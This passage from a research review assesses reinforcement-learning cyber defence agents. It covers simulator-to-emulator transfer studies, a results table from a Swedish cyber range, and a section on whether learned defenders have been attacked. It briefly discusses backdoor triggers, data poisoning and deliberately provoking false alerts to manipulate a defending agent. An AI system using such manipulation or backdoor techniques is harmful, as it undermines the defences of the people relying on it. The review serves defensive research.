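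A single attack therefore removes all protection from a machine that Blue has patched once, whereas a real patch keeps working however often someone tries the old exploit. Tholl and colleagues meant the subtraction to represent reconnaissance and to stop Blue from relying too heavily on patches. PPO learned about as well with the new actions as with the old ones. This shows that the extended simulator is still usable for training, but not that its defenders would do better on a real network.

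Some of Bates and colleagues' defenders restored a machine at all 100 steps of an episode because nothing in the reward discouraged it. On a working network, this would have kept at least one machine out of service at all times.

### Simulators paired with emulators

Running the same agent in a simulator and an emulator can reveal such errors. In 2021, Molina-Markham and colleagues argued that designers should check their models of networks and attackers this way.

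CybORG's first emulator trial tested attackers, which succeeded 66% of the time, or 82% excluding the four that failed every time. Du and Kiekintveld nevertheless cite the 66% rate as evidence that defenders perform worse outside the simulator.

In *CyGIL*, Li, Fayad and Taylor (2021) trained agents directly on emulated networks instead of in a simulator, using the tools of professional penetration testers. They began with attackers and planned to add defenders later. Because training on real software is slow, a later version of CyGIL records what happens in the emulator and builds a simulator from the records. This simulator, described in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023), is a finite-state machine, a list of situations and the actions that lead from one to another. Agents use the same actions in the simulator as in the emulator, but training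 takes a fraction of the time.

This simulator cannot predict the result of a move that nobody tried in the emulator. *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023), which presents the system as preliminary, reports that the recorded data were enough for the test cases so far. The same data might not be enough to test a defender against an adversarial policy, because such an attacker looks for the unusual sequences of moves that are likely to be missing from the records.

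Janisch, Pevný and Lisý trained their attacker in a simulator and ran it once on a network of ten virtual hosts, including the router and the attacker's own machine. It reached a sensitive host and recovered the data there within 17 steps, despite a few pointless scans. This single run shows that transfer from the simulator is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

CAESAR, which Miles describes, pairs a simulator with an emulator in Amazon's cloud and trains both attackers and defenders. Its designers based each simulated action on something commercial security tools can do. Training in the simulator was more than 1,000 times faster than on a real system. Miles reports a first successful transfer to the emulator but gives no scores.

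A British defence programme also tried to move an agent from the simulator PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, an environment of virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues relay an account that this had some success but required a great deal of engineering.

### Measuring a network first

Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, used measurements from an emulated network to build their simulator. Their method has three steps:

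1. Emulate the network and record its alerts, both with and without an intrusion.
2. Build a simulator that produces alerts with the same statistics, and train the attacker and the defender in it.
3. Test the learned strategies in the emulator.

The emulated network had 31 devices and a stream of clients, and it ran Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. Hammar and Stadler recorded 23,000 time steps of 30 seconds each, or eight days of activity. They added up the alerts at each step, giving more weight to serious ones, then estimated how likely each total was with and without an intrusion.

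The defender uses these two distributions to update its belief b, the probability that an intrusion is under way. Leaving aside the chance that the attacker starts or stops during the step, the update after an alert total of o is

b′ / (1 − b′) = b / (1 − b) × f₁(o) / f₀(o)

where f₁(o) is the probability of that total during an intrusion and f₀(o) its probability otherwise. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 20% chance of an intrusion, and then observes a total that is four times as likely during one. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so b becomes 50%.

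The defender has seven responses, which it must use in a fixed order. The first revokes user certificates and recovers accounts, and the last blocks all outside traffic, including traffic from legitimate clients. The defender decides only when to use the next response. Hammar and Stadler proved that a good strategy is to act once b passes a threshold, so training only has to find seven thresholds for the defender and 14 for the attacker.

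The attacker decides when to begin and when to withdraw. It knows everything the defender has observed and done, and each side repeatedly trains against the other's past strategies. One training run took about five hours in the simulator, plus 12 hours of testing in the emulator. Over four runs, the approximate exploitability fell to a low level in both the simulator and the emulator. Intrusions lasted two steps on average against the learned defender and three against a rule based on Snort's own recommendations. A rule that responded to every alert almost eliminated intrusions, but only because it tended to use up all seven responses and cut off the clients before an intrusion began.

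This is good evidence that a simulator built from measurements can produce a strategy that works in the emulator, but the problem is much simpler than CAGE 2. The simulator records only whether an intrusion is under way, not which machines the intruder holds. In their survey of simulators, Nyberg and colleagues say the models on Hammar and Stadler's platform are often highly abstract. The attacker can learn only when to attack. It draws its commands at random from a list, so it cannot learn to prefer the ones that raise few alerts. An attacker that learned to do this would change f₁, and the defender's beliefs would then be wrong.

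In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) addressed outdated measurements. Their defender maintains several possible models of the network, gives more weight to those that best explain recent alerts, and replans as it goes. They tested it on a digital twin (a virtual copy) of a network with 64 servers. Halfway through the test, the traffic changed so that ordinary clients set off high-priority alerts 30% of the time, as often as the attacker had before the change.

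A Snort setting that blocked only traffic raising high-priority alerts disturbed few clients but let more attacks through, while a stricter setting stopped more attacks but disturbed more clients. The adaptive defender combined the advantages of both. But its two candidate models matched the two traffic patterns in the test exactly, so it only had to detect when the traffic switched between them. Hammar and colleagues used only simulation to examine defenders whose candidate models were all wrong. The attacker on the digital twin also followed a fixed strategy.

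### Thirty-seven machines and five people

Nyberg and colleagues ran the most demanding test of simulator-trained defenders described here. Their network of 37 virtual machines ran on a cyber range, a platform for security exercises, at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated attack tool called Lore entered through a machine that the defender could not monitor or act on. In its "Guided" setting, Lore took the fastest route to a payroll server, while in its "Exploratory" setting it chose targets more randomly.

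The defenders could only switch off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network, and they could not undo either action. At each time step, they received a penalty for every compromised machine, based on how sensitive its data were, and for every machine they had switched off, based on how much the organisation needed it. A mistaken shutdown therefore kept adding to the total penalty until the two-hour episode ended. The penalty for blocking a machine's traffic was half that for switching it off.

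Nyberg and colleagues trained two graph-based defenders on 2 million simulated steps with varying networks and attackers. One learned from perfect alerts, and the other learned with a 1% chance of a false alert and a 1% chance of a missed alert for each possible attack step. The researchers compared both with a rule that responded to every alert, a defender that did nothing and five people experienced in analysing logs. The table gives average losses with simulated users active. The numbers in brackets split each loss into the part caused by the attacker and the part caused by the defender's own actions.

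| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 (2,883 + 0) | 10,875 (10,875 + 0) |
| Responds to every alert | 9,525 (1,479 + 8,046) | 12,157 (2,050 + 10,107) |
| Learned from perfect alerts | 13,205 (1,435 + 11,770) | 14,270 (1,815 + 12,456) |
| Learned from noisy alerts | 5,812 (1,655 + 4,157) | 8,597 (3,032 + 5,565) |
| People | 2,956 (2,141 + 815) | 2,875 (1,806 + 1,069) |

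Of the two learned defenders, only the one trained with noise was more efficient overall than the rule, although the paper's abstract reports this for both. The second usually limited the attacker's damage more than any other defence, but it did so by switching off much of the network, and it did worse than the rule in all four combinations of attacker and user activity.

Against the Guided attacker, none of the automated defenders did as well as doing nothing. This result depends partly on how heavily the scoring weights the attacker's damage. The noise-trained defender would have matched doing nothing only if that damage had counted about 3.4 times as much, or 1.25 times as much with no users present. Human defenders did far better than the automated ones because they recognised most false alerts, though only five people took part.

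Adding 1% noise to the simulator, a simple change, more than halved the loss against the Guided attacker, even though the false-alert rate on the cyber range was higher, at 1.7% without users and 3.3% with them. A simulator with the measured rates might have produced an even better defender. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that their approach is "far from being practical" for a real organisation, mainly because it is sensitive to false alerts.

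### Training without a simulator

FOE-Dreamer avoids the transfer problem by training the defender on the network it will protect. That network is an emulation with real software, scripted users and scripted attackers, though Du and Kiekintveld call it an operational network. The defender checks the network every five seconds and can isolate or reboot a machine, increase its logging, set up a decoy, or wait.

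An episode takes about eight minutes, so live experience is scarce. FOE-Dreamer uses it to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the defender will observe next and what reward it will receive. In each round, FOE-Dreamer runs the defender through one live episode in each of eight copies of the network, updates the world model, and then trains the defender on sequences that the model generates. Training is limited to three days, which allows at most about 4,100 live episodes, or 415,000 steps, a sixth of the number Bates and colleagues used in each simulated run.

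The world model keeps separate records of what the defender's actions change and what users do anyway. A third component predicts the attacker's next move. The table shows average returns over five training runs against an attacker that withdraws at the first sign of a decoy (Avoidant) and one that often carries on (Enticed).

| Defender | Avoidant | Enticed |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
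| Without the separate record of users | −62 | −48 |
| Also without the attacker model | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow, a standard method without a world model | −102 | −76 |
| Hand-written rules | −138 | −88 |
| Does nothing | −178 | −285 |

A plain world model accounts for almost half of FOE-Dreamer's advantage over Rainbow, and the two additions account for the rest. The comparison is not quite even, because FOE-Dreamer also learned from a record of what the attacker did at each step. The researchers had that record because they ran the attacker themselves, but an organisation training a defender during real intrusions would not have it.

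In live training, the defender also learned to prefer isolating a machine to rebooting it when the two were otherwise equally useful, because isolation took less than a second and rebooting took two to six seconds. It could not have learned this in CAGE 2, where every action takes one step.

### Did anyone attack the agent?

Unlike most of the robustness research, the emulated tests check whether an agent works outside its simulator. Almost none of these tests include an opponent that targets the agent.

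| Study | Machines | Opponent in the emulated test | Attack on the learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NASimEmu* | 10 | None, the learned agent was the attacker | No |
| Miles, on CAESAR | Not given | Not described | None reported |
| Hammar and Stadler | 31 | Learns when to start and stop | Yes, through timing alone |
| Hammar and colleagues (2025) | 64 | Fixed strategy | No |
| Nyberg and colleagues | 37 | Automated tool with two settings | No |
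| Du and Kiekintveld | 8 | Two scripts | Explicitly excluded |

None of these studies falsified observations, poisoned training data or trained an attacker to choose its individual moves against an already trained defender. Du and Kiekintveld excluded attackers that learn, as well as tampering with the defender.

Nyberg and colleagues' experiment nevertheless came close, by accident, to an attack on the defending agents. In its Exploratory setting, Lore scanned office machines that it could not capture. The scans raised alerts, and the defenders blocked or switched off machines in response, to their own detriment. An intruder who understood the defender could do the same deliberately, from a machine the defender could not reach. Molina-Markham and colleagues had proposed this kind of indirect manipulation in 2021. Here it needed no access to the agent's inputs, and it would have worked best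 against the defender trained on perfect alerts.

### Deployment, and the attackers of late 2026

The Oak Ridge researchers wrote in 2024 that autonomous defence agents were not in practical use, and Tholl and colleagues wrote the same in 2025 of agents trained in CybORG. In November 2026 Rice, Park and Kwasinski still knew of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. A company or a military might have one without saying so, but there is no sign in the published research that the field is ready. Dudman and Bull list a trial on an emulated network with a real intrusion detection system as a future step, and would start with an agent that only advises human operators.

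*The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* describes a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which separate contractors build the simulator, the emulator and the agents. The agents must then work in part of an existing network. Even success there would not show that they would work for other organisations, which have different priorities and whose networks supply different data.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November it had seen a marked rise since September in intrusions by people using AI. The agency described these intrusions as faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

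The last two points are reassuring for simulator designers, since a script that uses familiar techniques is not badly out of date. Attacker speed is a bigger problem. In CAGE 2, Red gets one move for each of Blue's, however fast a real attacker might be. On the Swedish cyber range, Lore needed about two hours to reach its goals when undisturbed, so a defender that checked for alerts every 30 seconds had up to 240 chances to act, but would have at most 24 against an attacker ten times as fast.

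Lower costs and greater persistence let attackers try many times, but a benchmark episode contains one intrusion and then resets the network. A defender that stops 95% of intrusions looks excellent in such a test, yet if an attacker makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Repeated attempts also give the attacker more opportunities to learn how the defender reacts, which an attacker following a fixed script never does.

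### Real weaknesses or artefacts?

Some attacks in simulators have no obvious counterpart on a real network. The CAGE 2 backdoor's trigger was an input that no network activity could switch on. Wrecker did much of its damage by returning to captured machines to disrupt them again, and CAGE 4 deducts points for each disruption. On a real network, attacking a service that is already down might make little difference.

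Trained agents also learn behaviour that suits only one simulator. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained attackers in Cyberwheel and moved them to another simulator, NetSecGame, without retraining. They translated the observations and actions of both simulators into a common set of attack stages. The attackers' success rate was 99.1% in Cyberwheel but 47.4% in NetSecGame, compared with 0.2% for random moves. Part of the drop may come from NetSecGame's harder task.

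Saika and colleagues then added a neural network that makes observations from the two simulators look alike, and report that this reduced the gap between the success rates by 70%. The gap shrank because the attacker's success rate in Cyberwheel fell to 60.5%, while its rate in NetSecGame fell only slightly, to 45.2%. The network was much more useful for a transfer to CyberBattleSim, where the attacker won all 20 episodes with it and none without it.

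If an attacker's success rate halves when it moves to a different simulator, a weakness it finds in one simulated defender may also be specific to that simulator. The number of points lost certainly does not carry over, because it depends on each simulator's reward.

The failures deserve to be taken most seriously when their cause does not depend on a simulator's details. On any network, a policy that has learned facts about particular machines will make mistakes when those machines change places. A policy that treats alerts as reliable will respond to false ones, as the Swedish experiment found on virtual machines running real software. An attacker that can practise against a fixed defender will do at least as well as one that cannot, although the size of the advantage is unknown outside simulators.

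Many of the simplifications also favour the defender. CAGE 2 detects almost every exploit and carries out every response within one step. A defender that fails under those conditions is unlikely to be safe when alerts are less reliable and responses slower, unless a fault in the program caused the failure. But doing well in the simulator is weak evidence of safety.

Repeating an attack in a second environment would help distinguish a real weakness from an artefact. *Trident* partly did this by attacking defenders in both CAGE 4 and Cyberwheel, which different teams wrote. But it produced separate attack programs for each, so it did not test whether one attack works in both. A more direct test would use the Swedish cyber range. Nyberg and colleagues have published their simulator and the data from all 134 episodes, so other researchers could train an attacker in the simulator to provoke needless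 shutdowns. The Swedish team could then run that attacker on the 37 machines.
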